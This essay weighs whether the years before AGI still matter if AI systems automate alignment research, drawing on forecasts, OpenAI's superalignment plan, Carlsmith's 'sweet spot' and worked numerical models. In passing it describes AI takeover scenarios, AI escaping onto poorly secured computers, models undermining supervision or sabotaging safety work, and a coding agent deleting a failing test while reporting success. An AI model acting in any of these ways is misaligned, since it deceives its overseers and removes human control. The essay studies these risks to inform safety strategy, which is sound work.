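# Does calendar time before AGI matter once AI does alignment research?

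## What the question asks

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do virtually all intellectual work at least as well as human experts. Many people who study the dangers of AI believe that the sooner AGI arrives, the more likely it is to end in catastrophe, because the world will have had less time to learn how to make it safe. Others reply that AI systems will do most of this safety research themselves, shortly before AI becomes dangerous, and that the year AGI arrives therefore matters much less than it seems to. The disagreement affects whether to slow AI development and, if so, when a slowdown would do the most good.

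### Terms

An AGI could draft a merger contract as well as a good corporate lawyer and check a bridge design as well as a structural engineer. A chess program that beats every human player is not an AGI, because it can only play chess. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses nearly the same standard for what it calls top-expert-dominating AI, a system at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

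A timeline is the number of years from now until AGI arrives. If AGI arrives in December 2028, the timeline as of December 2026 is two years, which almost anyone would call short. But people use the word loosely. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists six events that someone quoting a date might mean, from the building of a system with some particular ability to the death of every living person. Two forecasters who both say "2028" may therefore disagree by years about when the same event will happen.

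Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, and on checking that they do. For example, if a programmer asks a coding agent to make a failing test pass, an aligned agent fixes the bug, while a misaligned one might delete the test and report success. An alignment researcher looks for training methods that prevent the deletion and ways to catch it when it happens.

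Takeover means that misaligned AI systems permanently remove humanity's control over its future. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, AI agents automate coding and AI research and create smarter and smarter versions of themselves. In one possible ending, they kill all humans by mid-2030 to make room for solar panels and data centres (summarised in Irish Examiner, 2026, *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*). A takeover could also happen without killing anyone, if human decisions could no longer change what happens next.

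The dispute depends on distinguishing the timeline, which is the calendar time before AGI, from the window, which is the period between AI that can do much of alignment research and AI that could take over if misaligned. If a company has a system in March 2028 that can devise and run most alignment experiments, and a system in March 2029 that can seize control, the window is 12 months. If the same two systems appeared in March 2038 and March 2039 instead, the timeline would be about ten years longer, but the window would still be 12 months.

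### The usual argument

The case that short timelines raise risk usually goes by quickly, as something everybody knows. Written out, it has four premises and a conclusion.

1. If AGI arrives sooner, people will have put fewer researcher-years into alignment. A thousand researchers contribute 2,000 researcher-years in two years and 10,000 in ten.
2. Fewer researcher-years produce less accumulated knowledge: fewer training methods that work, and fewer tests that expose a misaligned system.
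3. Institutions will be less prepared. Legislatures, regulators and companies' own safety teams need time to write rules, hire competent staff and find out which procedures fail.
4. Developers who know less, and who answer to weaker checks, are more likely to deploy misaligned AI, either because they cannot tell that it is misaligned or because nobody stops them.
5. Therefore short timelines raise the chance of takeover.

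Hardly anyone disputes the arithmetic about researcher-years. The step from researcher-years to knowledge is less secure, because it assumes that people do most of the research and that a year of their work yields roughly as much whenever they do it. The point about institutions is somewhat separate, because a parliament needs time to hold hearings and pass a law even if AI systems write excellent drafts. Institutions also show little sign of having used the time they had. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has described society as "massively underpreparing" for the risks of very capable AI.

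McAleese (2022) observed that researchers had spent much effort predicting when advanced AI would arrive and very little asking which date would be best. The paper, *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, was an early systematic treatment of the second question. It deals with superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than the best human minds in practically every field, and with existential risk, the chance of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster.

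The calculation begins with a guess at how likely a superintelligence built in 2022 would have been to cause an existential catastrophe. McAleese thought the figure could be 90% or higher with no alignment work at all. The philosopher Toby Ord had put the risk from AI over the whole century at about 10%, assuming that humanity would make a serious effort to reduce it. McAleese settled on 50%, between the two, and called it very uncertain. McAleese then assumed that each year of alignment research would remove about one percentage point, so the risk would approach zero after about 50 years.

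McAleese weighed that gain against two kinds of risk from waiting. State risks, such as asteroid strikes or nuclear war, build up for as long as humanity remains exposed to them. Step risks come with a particular event, such as the invention of a dangerous technology. On Ord's estimates, state risks together add about 0.003 percentage points a year, some 300 times less than a year of alignment research removes. If waiting carried no other risk, humanity could reasonably wait a thousand years.

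Step risks from technologies other than AI are far larger. Engineered pandemics and other hazards, some of them unforeseen, add up to about an 8% existential risk over the century, close to Ord's 10% for AI. An aligned superintelligence could help humanity through those dangers, so a later arrival means facing more of them without its help. McAleese therefore concludes that delay tends to lower total existential risk if the risk from AI is high relative to the sum of the other risks, and to raise it if the risk from AI is relatively low.

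That is weaker than the usual argument because McAleese's condition concerns all existential risks added together. If only the risk from AI is counted, each year of delay helps in McAleese's model. Even for the total, the numbers lean towards delay. An 8% risk spread evenly over a century is less than a tenth of a percentage point a year, compared with a gain of one point from delay. The hedge makes sense only because the risk may not be spread evenly. A single invention could bring most of the danger at once, and McAleese did not claim to know how the danger would change over the century.

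The assumption of steady progress is more doubtful. McAleese named three things that would make progress uneven. Returns might diminish as researchers finish the easy problems. The number of researchers might grow. And alignment work might become more valuable as superintelligence gets nearer, because researchers would be experimenting on systems built like the dangerous ones rather than on predecessors that worked differently. McAleese guessed that these effects would combine into something roughly linear, and added that even uneven progress has a steady average rate. But any curve has an average rate, which doesn't show when most of the progress happens. If most of it comes in the final year, an extra year added long before then removes much less than one point, while one added at the end removes much more. The model also includes only human researchers, even in the growing workforce McAleese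 had in mind.

### How near the forecasts now are

The forecasts that McAleese collected in 2022 mostly put even odds on human-level or transformative AI by about 2040. Some forecasters now expect it within a year or two. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 10, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's new forecasts. The project's forecasters all think a superhuman AI researcher will likely arrive in 2027, meaning roughly an AI that a company would rather rely on alone than a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They put a 35–65% chance on top-expert-dominating AI, the milestone closest to AGI, arriving before 2028. The forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

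The group's forecasts had changed a lot in a short time. When *AI 2027* came out, its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had a median of 2028 for the start of runaway AI progress, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, and other members of the team expected it later. After the team's forecasts had slipped later still, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is AI that a leading company would keep over its human software engineers if it had to choose. By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave medians for the same milestone of November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Halstead) and January 2030 (Lifland). Lifland gave a 10% chance that it would arrive by June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would not arrive before October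 2070.

In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, gave the superhuman AI researcher an even chance of arriving before 2029. Less than three months later, everyone in the group thought a 2027 arrival likely. The shift for top-expert-dominating AI is harder to determine. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's August post quoted Kokotajlo as giving it a 23% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, well below the bottom of the November range.

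This was mostly due to an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up, and Lifland and colleagues translated this into a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. Under even their most aggressive model in August, the chance of an acceleration that large by November was less than 4%. They then projected the arrival of the superhuman AI researcher in several ways. A straight-line extension of the recent trend in research taste, the skill of choosing worthwhile experiments, gives July or September 2027. Extending employees' own reports of how much AI speeds up their work gives mid-2028. The group's full model, restricted to the runs that match the 1.7-fold figure, gives a median of February 2027.

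That is a lot to conclude from one estimate about one company, and METR would not have been surprised by any speed-up from 1.3-fold to threefold. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, but would be surprised to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028 if nobody slows down. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, accepts that AI is speeding up AI research but denies that superintelligence must follow soon. Mastering fields outside AI research may require data from those fields, which takes time to collect, and METR's report contains no evidence on that point. Tadepalli's objection weakens the forecast for AI that dominates top experts more than the forecast for a superhuman AI researcher.

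If these dates are roughly right, the usual argument is bleak. Lifland and colleagues write that companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, and they call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Mowshowitz has seen no plan that would make a superintelligence built in 2027 likely to go well, and concludes "We need more time". He also reports the alignment researcher Paul Christiano's prediction that AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. Yet at McAleese's rate of one point a year, AGI in 2030 would be only three points safer than AGI in 2027. Either a year of delay adds far more safety than that, at least at some stage, or a few years' difference in when AGI arrives does not decide the outcome.

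### The counterargument and what it might establish

The counterargument is that AI systems will do most alignment research, and will do so much so quickly that people's earlier work will be a small part of the total. The total therefore depends on the length of the window in which AI is good enough to do the research but not yet able to take over. If AGI came ten years later and the window stayed the same length, the world would reach the dangerous period knowing only a little more.

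In automated alignment research, AI systems propose the ideas, run the experiments and interpret the results. Suppose, for illustration, that AI systems do the equivalent of 100,000 human researcher-years of work during the window. Increasing the earlier human work from 2,000 to 10,000 researcher-years, a difference that looked decisive in the usual argument, would then raise the total by less than a tenth.

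This can lead to a strong claim, that the arrival date does not matter at all, or a weaker one, that it matters less than the length of the window. If the window lasts six months in two worlds but opens in 2027 in one and 2037 in the other, the strong claim implies that both worlds are equally dangerous. The weaker claim allows that the later world may well be safer, but holds that adding a month to the window lowers risk more than adding a month before it opens.

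The modest claim is compatible with a long delay being very valuable. If a month inside the window does ten times as much good as a month before it, a ten-year delay before the window is worth as much as an extra year inside it. Someone who accepts only this claim has a reason to save a hard-won slowdown for the window, but still has reason to care whether AGI arrives in 2027 or 2037.

The bold claim also assumes that AGI's arrival date does not affect the length of the window between useful and dangerous AI. If AGI that arrives early also tends to go from useful to dangerous faster, the date matters even if nothing learned in the preceding years helped. Defending the claim also requires rebutting the premise about institutions, which the productivity of AI researchers does not obviously affect.

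How much of the counterargument survives turns on four questions:

- Can AI do the alignment research that matters, including the parts where people cannot easily tell good work from bad?
- How long will the window last, and does early arrival shorten it?
- How much AI labour would companies give to alignment, when the same systems could be building more capable AI?
- At what point does a month of delay reduce risk the most?

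## The case that the window matters more than the date

The counterargument took shape in 2023, when AI systems could write passable essays and short programs but could not carry out research on their own. *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published on February 24 of that year by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, is mostly about introducing AGI to the world gradually, but later versions of the argument depend on two of its claims. The first is that OpenAI's best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. The second is that in the longer term OpenAI would use AI to come up with new ideas for alignment. If the best work needs the most capable models, a year of research shortly before AGI is worth more than one much earlier. And if AI can supply the ideas, the number of human researchers no longer limits how much research gets done.

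*Sam Altman Planning for AGI and beyond*, an online discussion of Altman's statement, includes the passage in which he sorted possible futures by whether AGI comes soon or late and whether takeoff is fast or slow. Takeoff is the period of accelerating progress that begins when AI automates most of the work of building better AI. Altman wrote that many people at OpenAI thought the safest combination was for AGI to come soon and takeoff to be slow. They thought AGI's early arrival would probably make takeoff slower, and a slow takeoff would give people more time to solve the safety problem by experiment.

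On this argument, a short timeline is better only if it produces a slower takeoff and the time gained during takeoff is worth more than the time lost before it. If takeoff is equally slow either way, a long timeline offers everything a short one does, plus extra years beforehand.

Several readers suspected that Altman was justifying what OpenAI already wanted to do. One pointed out that he had cited a build-up of unused computing power as a reason to fear AGI arriving late, but later tried to raise money to make AI chips. The suspicion is reasonable, but it only reduces the weight that OpenAI's endorsement deserves, and the argument has to be judged separately.

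### Why late research may be worth more

Alignment researchers in 2013 did not know what kind of machine they would have to align, and hardly any of them expected the most capable AI systems of 2023 to be language models, which learn by predicting text. For several years, agents that learn from scratch to maximise a simple score, by trial and error in games, seemed a likelier route to AGI. Such an agent would have learned almost nothing about what people want, so researchers would have had to work out how to specify human values themselves. A language model learns a great deal about human preferences from its training text, so the difficulty is instead getting it to act on them.

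Another surprise of that size would make today's research obsolete in the same way. Most of the useful work would then happen in the last few years before AGI, once its design was clear. It would make little difference whether AGI arrived in five years as a language model or in fifteen as something nobody has thought of yet.

That conclusion depends on the delay bringing a new design. If language models do lead to AGI, research on the right kind of system has been under way since about 2020, and moving AGI from 2027 to 2030 would add three years of it. In that case, the history of language models is still a good reason to discount work from 2013, but a much weaker reason to discount work from 2026.

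Some experiments also need capable models. Nobody can test whether a monitor catches a deceptive AI until an AI can deceive, and research on deception was largely theoretical before GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. OpenAI's remark about its best safety work fits this pattern but is weak evidence. The company did not say which work it meant, as a reader in *Sam Altman Planning for AGI and beyond* noticed. The nearest thing to an example is the move from the first version of GPT-3 to InstructGPT and ChatGPT, which OpenAI described as more aligned and easier to steer. Besides, a company that spends most of its effort on its newest models will do most of its good work on them, whether or not older models would have served as well. In 2023 researchers still had years of unfinished work on existing models, such as finding out what goes on inside them, so the need for capable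 models was no reason to hurry towards the next one.

Something similar may hold for institutions, whose need for time was a separate premise of the usual argument. OpenAI argued that a gradual transition lets policymakers see what AI does, experience its benefits and drawbacks, and put regulation in place. It added that most expert predictions about the field had been wrong, which makes it hard to plan for systems that nobody has seen. A parliament that drafted rules in 2015 for the AI of 2025 would have had to guess what that AI would be like. But few legislatures can pass a major law in six months, so late time is worth more to institutions only if there is enough of it to put regulation in place.

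The post *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* disputed the views of the alignment researcher Paul Christiano and argued that people worried about AI should almost never speed up its progress. In a reply, Christiano guessed that most of the safety community's work is at least ten times less valuable than work done closer to catastrophe. He also thought the world would probably be in a better position if someone had built GPT-3 in 2010. AI might then have reached its 2023 level by 2018. Progress from there would have been slower because developers would have used up the easy improvements sooner, and researchers would have had more years with models worth studying.

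Christiano gave a simple way to judge such trades. If faster progress takes away a year now and adds half a year later, the trade breaks even when later years are twice as valuable, and is well worth making when they are ten times as valuable. But he did not recommend it in 2023, because he thought faster progress had probably gone from helpful to harmful around the time of GPT-3. He thought time had already become much more valuable by 2023, so there was less to gain by trading it for time later. He said he might well change his mind in retrospect if really good safety work turned out not to have started yet.

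These are one researcher's guesses, and the half year that comes back is disputed. The post had already argued that removing a backlog of undiscovered abilities is the same as discovering them sooner. Still, Christiano's position shows that someone can believe late time is far more valuable and also prefer AGI to arrive later.

### From human researchers to AI researchers

So far the argument would work even if people did all the research. The window could be decisive because AI might replace them. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023), by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, points out that developers trained AI systems partly by having people judge their output, which people cannot do reliably when a system is much smarter than they are. Leike and Sutskever therefore proposed to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher, run it on vast amounts of computing power, and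 use it to align superintelligence in stages.

Leike described the plan more plainly in the 2023 AXRP podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike*. OpenAI would train an automated alignment researcher, then ask it to figure out how to align superintelligence. *AISN #14*, an issue of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, explains that the automated researcher would align a somewhat more capable system, which would align one more capable still, and so on. Nobody would have to align a superintelligence directly, as long as each system could align the next.

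Human level is a sensible target because an AI at that level can replace a researcher, and people still have some chance of checking what it does. A university needs years to train another alignment researcher, but a company that has one automated researcher can run a thousand copies as soon as it has the chips. The amount of alignment research would then depend mainly on how much computing power the company used for it and for how long, and hardly at all on how many people had entered the field in the previous decade.

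People would first have to align the automated researcher itself, and Leike and Sutskever divided that job into three parts:

- *Training.* Other AI systems would help people evaluate work that is too difficult to judge unaided. Researchers would also study how a model behaves on tasks that nobody can supervise.
- *Validation.* Automated searches would look for bad behaviour, and for signs of trouble inside the model.
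- *Stress tests.* The team would deliberately train misaligned models and find out whether its methods caught them. If it trained a model to plant hidden flaws in code, for instance, and the checks passed the model as safe, the checks would need more work.

OpenAI gave itself four years, until mid-2027, to solve the whole alignment problem and promised the work a fifth of the computing power it had already secured.

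Under the plan, people still have to use the earlier years to make the first automated researcher trustworthy. Trust in the AI's later research depends on this work, so the two can't simply be added together. If people finish it, another decade of human research may add little, but otherwise the company will have thousands of automated researchers whose results it can't trust. Leike and Sutskever acknowledged that their assumptions might fail, for example if models learned to detect and undermine supervision during training. The counterargument is therefore strongest where little preparatory work is needed or people have already done it.

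### The sweet spot

An automated researcher is useful only if it arrives before AI that can take over. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in the 2025 essay *AI for AI safety*, worked out what that requires. He calls the favourable range of AI ability the "sweet spot" and gives it two conditions:

1. The most advanced AI systems are capable enough to improve humanity's handling of AI risk radically, provided that people can get them to use those abilities.
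2. The same systems have no real option of disempowering humanity, given the precautions that people have taken.

The precautions help determine where the sweet spot ends. An AI that could copy itself onto poorly defended computers around the world might be unable to escape if those computers were secure. Better cybersecurity or monitoring would keep a more capable system inside the sweet spot, and AI systems could help secure the computers.

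The sweet spot is a range of ability, and the window is the time the world spends in it. The window is therefore long if the range is wide or if AI crosses it slowly. How AI improves also matters. If a company uses its gains to run ten times as many automated researchers of the same ability, it gets more research done without leaving the sweet spot, whereas making each researcher smarter brings it closer to the end of the range.

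Carlsmith acknowledges that ability is not really a single quantity. A system might be a superb hacker but a mediocre alignment researcher. If AI develops the skills needed for takeover before those needed for alignment research, there is no sweet spot, however gradual progress is overall. AI might also be able to help governments negotiate before it can help with alignment.

Carlsmith describes a family of strategies in which people reach the sweet spot, or create one through precautions, and stay there as long as possible. They learn to draw out the abilities that help with safety, then have AI do an enormous amount of safety work. The last step is "Hopefully things are a lot better after that." Eventually people will either have to stop building more capable AI or build systems that could disempower humanity. Carlsmith expects that safety will then depend, at least partly, on those systems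 choosing not to. So a long window is valuable only if people come out of it with much better ways of shaping AI systems' motivations.

AI systems could do safety work other than alignment research, such as forecasting which capabilities are dangerous or designing ways to verify that countries are keeping an agreement to slow down. This strengthens the case for the window because these systems would not have to solve the whole alignment problem before the window closes. They could help keep it open by producing a demonstration of danger that persuaded governments to stop, or a reliable way to check that they had stopped.

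Carlsmith wants AI to do alignment research mainly because companies will also use AI to build more capable AI systems, which will then speed up the building of the next ones. If human researchers have to keep up with that unaided, he thinks the likely result is AI that nobody can control, at least if alignment is fairly hard and development does not slow down much. This would be as true in 2040 as in 2027. With a longer timeline, researchers would start with more knowledge, but they would still work more slowly than the AI systems being used to build more capable AI.

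He is far from confident that the plan will work. There may be no sweet spot, or it may be so narrow that AI passes through it before anyone gets much out of it. AI systems may have the right abilities but people may be unable to elicit them, perhaps because nobody can tell good safety work from bad or because the systems sabotage it. Companies may also spend too little on safety work.

Carlsmith thinks slowing AI development remains extremely important even if AI can do alignment research, and that on hard versions of the problem "we will still need as much time as possible". But he suggests that if people can slow development only for a limited time, slowing it inside the sweet spot could achieve more than slowing it earlier. That supports the claim that the window matters more than the date. He does not make the stronger claim that the date makes no difference, and neither did Christiano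 or OpenAI in 2023.

### A worked example

In its strongest form, the argument combines these premises:

- **Late research is worth more.** A year of work on systems close to the dangerous ones teaches researchers much more than a year of earlier work. Christiano and OpenAI both held this in 2023.
- **AI can do the research.** This is the bet that Leike and Sutskever made.
- **AI can do it before it can take over.** Carlsmith states what this would take without promising that it will happen.
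- **Enough AI works on alignment.** The plans of OpenAI and Carlsmith both depend on an enormous quantity of AI labour.
- **Early arrival does not shorten the window.** Only the bold claim needs this premise. Altman believed something more favourable, that early arrival would slow takeoff.

An example with invented numbers shows how much each of these matters. Suppose that 1,000 people do alignment research, and compare a world in which the window opens after 3 years with one in which it opens after 10. The human researchers contribute 3,000 researcher-years in one world and 10,000 in the other. The AI contribution is

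*A = copies × speed × length of window × share working on alignment × useful fraction of their output*

where speed is relative to a human researcher and the length of the window is in years. With 100,000 copies at five times human speed and a window of half a year, with every copy working on alignment and all of the output useful, *A* is 250,000 researcher-years. The totals are 253,000 and 260,000. Seven more years of human research have raised the total by less than 3 percent.

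Suppose that only 5 percent of the copies work on alignment, because the company uses the rest to build better AI or rents them to customers. Suppose also that only a tenth of their output is useful, because people cannot tell which results are sound. *A* falls to 1,250, the totals are 4,250 and 11,250, and the later world's total is about 2.6 times as large. These two less favourable values restore most of the usual argument.

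| Change to the example | Premise it weakens | AI researcher-years | Total, window opens after 3 years | Total, window opens after 10 years | Later total ÷ earlier total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 250,000 | 253,000 | 260,000 | 1.03 |
| Window lasts one month | AI can do it before it can take over | 41,700 | 44,700 | 51,700 | 1.16 |
| A tenth of output is useful | AI can do the research | 25,000 | 28,000 | 35,000 | 1.25 |
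| 5 percent of copies do alignment work | Enough AI works on alignment | 12,500 | 15,500 | 22,500 | 1.45 |
| 5 percent of copies, a tenth useful | AI can do the research; enough AI works on alignment | 1,250 | 4,250 | 11,250 | 2.65 |
| No window | AI can do it before it can take over | 0 | 3,000 | 10,000 | 3.33 |

The later world is always 7,000 researcher-years ahead, so its percentage lead depends on the size of the AI contribution, *A*. For the lead to stay below 10 percent, *A* has to exceed 67,000, so more than about a quarter of what the copies could produce must become useful alignment research. That is a lot to ask of a company that could sell the same labour. For the later world to have less than twice as much research, 1.6 percent of their potential output is enough.

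The modest claim holds up better. A month before the window adds about 83 researcher-years. A month inside it adds about 41,700 under the favourable assumptions (500 times as much) and about 208 under the unfavourable ones (2.5 times as much). A month before the window adds more only if less than 0.2 percent of the copies' potential output is useful alignment research. Seven extra years of human research add as much as about five days of the window in the favourable case and nearly three years of it in the unfavourable one.

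So far the example has counted a human researcher-year as equally valuable whenever it happens. If work from before the window is worth only a tenth as much, as Christiano guessed for most of the safety community's work, the human contributions shrink to 300 and 1,000. Even with *A* at 1,250, the totals become 1,550 and 2,250, and the later world's lead drops from 165 percent to 45 percent. So if early research really is worth that little, someone who thinks the window matters more than the date can concede a good deal about AI labour and still keep much of the argument.

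The assumption about how early arrival affects the window's length can change the result more than any of this. Under the same favourable assumptions, if the window lasts three months when it opens early and six when it opens late, the totals are 128,000 and 260,000 researcher-years. The later world gets about twice as much research, almost entirely because its window is longer. If Altman was right that early arrival gives a longer window, say nine months, the earlier world gets 378,000 researcher-years and is well ahead.

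All these sums treat researcher-years as interchangeable, so that 100,000 copies working for six months at five times human speed accomplish as much as one researcher would in 250,000 years. But each copy completes only two and a half years of consecutive work before the window closes. If some steps in the research depend on the results of earlier ones, extra copies will not make up for the missing years.

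## The case that the years before the window still matter

The worked example added people's researcher-years to the AI's. Adding them is correct if an AI researcher gets the same amount done whatever people give it to start from, but research rarely works like that. A new assistant can be useful within a week if they inherit a tested procedure and a list of open questions, but may spend a year finding out what to measure if they inherit an empty laboratory. If AI researchers are at all similar, what people do beforehand changes the value of all the AI's later work.

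Suppose that 5 percent of the AI's work is useful after three years of preparation, and 15 percent after ten years. If every copy works on alignment and the window again lasts half a year, AI adds 12,500 useful researcher-years in the earlier world and 37,500 in the later one. Human work brings the totals to 15,500 and 47,500, so the later world gets about three times as much research. Running ten times as many copies would barely change that ratio, because both AI contributions would grow tenfold. In the original sum, the same increase would have made the human contribution negligible.

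These percentages are only illustrative, and they can't go above 100. If three good years made 80 percent of the AI's work useful, seven more could raise its useful output by a quarter at most. So on this view, extra years help only while there is still preparation left to do.

*Some thoughts on automating alignment research*, an essay by an employee of Open Philanthropy, a large AI safety funder, estimates how much research AI could do for a cautious developer with a small lead. It warns that this depends on how well the developer has prepared, so anyone who wants to rely on AI in this way should do a lot of alignment research in advance. But it adds that what people eventually understand may depend less on that early work than on whether developers are willing and able to slow down towards the end.

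### Steps that have to follow one another

In 2022 the alignment researcher Nate Soares distinguished research that many people can do in parallel from research that they can't. In his simple model, aligning an AGI takes 1,000 researcher-years. Of these, 900 come in five-year pieces that can be done in parallel, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 come in four pieces that each take 25 consecutive years, so even four people working at once can't finish any of them before year 25. If AGI is 26 years away, bringing it forward by two years is fatal in this model, even if the world gets all 900 researcher-years of the parallel work done in exchange.

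Serial time is the time that such consecutive steps need. Soares thought that observing how AI systems behave needs relatively little of it, since a thousand people can test a thousand behaviours, but that finding the right concepts for thinking about minds and goals needs a great deal. In his reading of the history of mathematics and physics, a field often builds on slightly wrong ideas until a new generation, trained on those ideas, sees what is wrong with them. A field that has to go through this three times won't manage it in five years, however many people join. He had also noticed that the leading alignment researchers hardly speed one another up, because each new one tends to pursue a different line of research.

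In the researcher-years example, each copy adds only 2.5 years of consecutive thought, while people have had three years in the earlier world and ten in the later one. If AI can take up a line of thought exactly where people left it, the longest possible chain of steps is 5.5 years in the earlier world and 12.5 in the later one. The later world therefore allows a chain more than twice as long, even though it has less than 3 percent more research.

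A month inside the window is worth five months before it in serial time, because the AI works five times as fast as people do, compared with 500 months in researcher-years under the favourable assumptions. The seven extra years of human work therefore add as much as about 17 months of the window when measured in serial time, rather than about five days.

But AI may think much faster than that. *Some thoughts on automating alignment research* gives a way to estimate the speed. It guesses that a language model can produce about 50 tokens (words or parts of words) a second in sequence, and supposes that matching one second of a human researcher's work takes 100 tokens, arranged as ten parallel streams of ten. The model gets through ten tokens in a fifth of a second, so it works at five times human speed. It also works around the clock, while a person works about eight hours a day, so it does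 15 months of consecutive research per calendar month. The essay describes the figure of 100 tokens as more or less made up. Elsewhere it considers models that think 10 to 100 times faster than people.

| Speed of AI relative to people | Serial years in a half-year window | Longest chain, window opens after 3 years | Longest chain, window opens after 10 years | Later ÷ earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
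| 5 times | 2.5 | 5.5 years | 12.5 years | 2.27 |
| 15 times | 7.5 | 10.5 years | 17.5 years | 1.67 |
| 50 times | 25 | 28 years | 35 years | 1.25 |
| 100 times | 50 | 53 years | 60 years | 1.13 |

If the AI works at 50 times human speed, both worlds can complete one of Soares's 25-year pieces, and at 15 times neither can. The extra seven years make the difference only if the speed is between 30 and 44 times. So being sure that alignment contains a long chain of steps isn't enough to tell whether a later AGI date would help. That also depends on how long the chain is and how fast the AI will be.

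Carlsmith writes in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* that if people can safely automate alignment research at the level of top human experts, they can do at least as well as they would have with human labour alone, "but much faster". Some of what slows human science should matter less when AI does the research. For example, a physicist may spend a career defending ideas learned as a student, but a company that wants a fresh view can start a new copy of an AI researcher without the last copy's notes.

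But the new copy will probably have many of the same blind spots. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026), an economist at the research group Epoch AI, points out that the biases of today's AI copies are highly correlated. He suggests that quantum mechanics might have progressed faster with one Einstein and one Bohr working on it than with a hundred copies of Einstein. He expects developers to eventually make AI teams more varied than human ones. But they may not manage this in time for a window of a few months.

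Thinking is also only part of research. Trammell notes that training runs and experiments consist partly of computations that have to wait for earlier ones. More chips let a company run more experiments at once, but only advances such as faster chips make each one shorter. If a line of research depends on a series of three-week training runs, each designed using the results of the last, at most eight fit in a half-year window, even if the AI needs no time to think between them. About 50 fit in three years, and more than 170 in ten. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an interview study, reports that computing power came up as a limiting factor in 11 interviews, although one participant expected human time to stop being a constraint altogether.

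Much alignment research doesn't involve such long runs. For example, a researcher can use an existing model to test in an afternoon whether a monitor detects lies. A long chain of theory, including Soares's 25-year pieces, may also be unnecessary if well-tested techniques are good enough to align each system with help from the one before, as OpenAI's plan assumed. Soares would say that it is too early to treat alignment as engineering, because nobody yet knows how to align a powerful AI even in principle. Trammell says hardly anyone has studied how well research in general divides among many workers. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem to see when the extra agents mostly duplicate work.

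If the long chains do exist, working harder can't make up for the missing years. On a short timeline, people can only start the slowest work first and leave AI the tasks that a thousand copies could later divide among themselves. That would reverse a common order of priorities, which puts the slowest work last because it is usually the least likely to produce anything before AGI arrives.

### Giving AI something to continue

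Nesov (2025), in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, argues that an unfinished research programme is valuable even if people alone could not have made it practical for decades, because a developer can tell capable AI to continue it. Without such a programme, the developer has to rely more on the AI's own judgement about what to work on, at a time when people may not know how far to trust it.

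Nesov's main example is agent foundations, the largely mathematical study of what it means for a system to have beliefs and goals and to make decisions. Even if this work needs 30 more years and AGI will arrive in two, two years could be enough to find out which questions are confused and which approaches have already failed. An AI that starts from those findings has less to rediscover, and people can better judge which direction it should take. Someone who expects AGI that soon might reasonably switch to monitoring current models, but Nesov thinks it worthwhile to make as much partial progress as possible even if only months remain.

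How much this is worth depends on how good AI becomes at choosing research problems. Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, argues that the main difficulty is now turning a vague worry into a precise question and deciding which questions matter, because AI is rapidly automating the work of carrying out the research. A company might want to know whether its model is "honest", for example, but an automated researcher needs to know what to count as a lie. AI can suggest definitions, but Africa thought in March 2026 that a person still had to judge whether a definition captured the original worry, and that this was unlikely to change within 18 months.

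That forecast ends in September 2027, about when the AI Futures Project's straight-line extension of the trend in research taste reaches the level of a superhuman AI researcher. If both are right, human direction will be most valuable just before it becomes unnecessary. But AI may learn to choose good experiments before it learns to judge whether a definition of honesty is the right one, because experiments produce results that developers can train on. Two people interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* similarly thought AI would easily produce many ideas but have more trouble telling the good from the bad.

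The recent successes of automated alignment research fit Nesov's picture reasonably well. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), AI systems worked on ten kinds of failure that public benchmarks or automated auditing tools could already measure, so they began with a definition of each problem and a way to measure progress. According to the paper, the results may not carry over to open-ended research, where nobody has supplied either. Someone who spends a year finding a way to measure another kind of failure may do more for alignment than someone who spends that year fixing it by hand.

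Even a small improvement in the direction of alignment research could be worth a lot if AI does a large amount of it. In the favourable case, where AI does 250,000 researcher-years of work, a theoretical project that saves one percent of that effort is worth 2,500 researcher-years. In the unfavourable case, where only 1,250 researcher-years are useful alignment work, the same one percent saving is worth 12.5. A large amount of AI labour can therefore make present work more valuable, which is nearly the opposite of the original counterargument, where it was the reason to discount that work.

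But in a reply to Nesov, the AI safety researcher Charbel-Raphaël Segerie warned that a flawed research programme might entrench bad ideas in the AI's work. He guessed that short timelines make long-term research about ten times less useful, mainly because the same people could be working on the safety of existing systems or on policy. He also suspected that theorists like Nesov's argument because it justifies continuing their current work. A tenfold reduction is compatible with Nesov's reasoning, but hardly with his title. Nesov has shown that such research keeps some value on a short timeline, but showing that it is the best use of a researcher's last two years would require comparing it with the alternatives.

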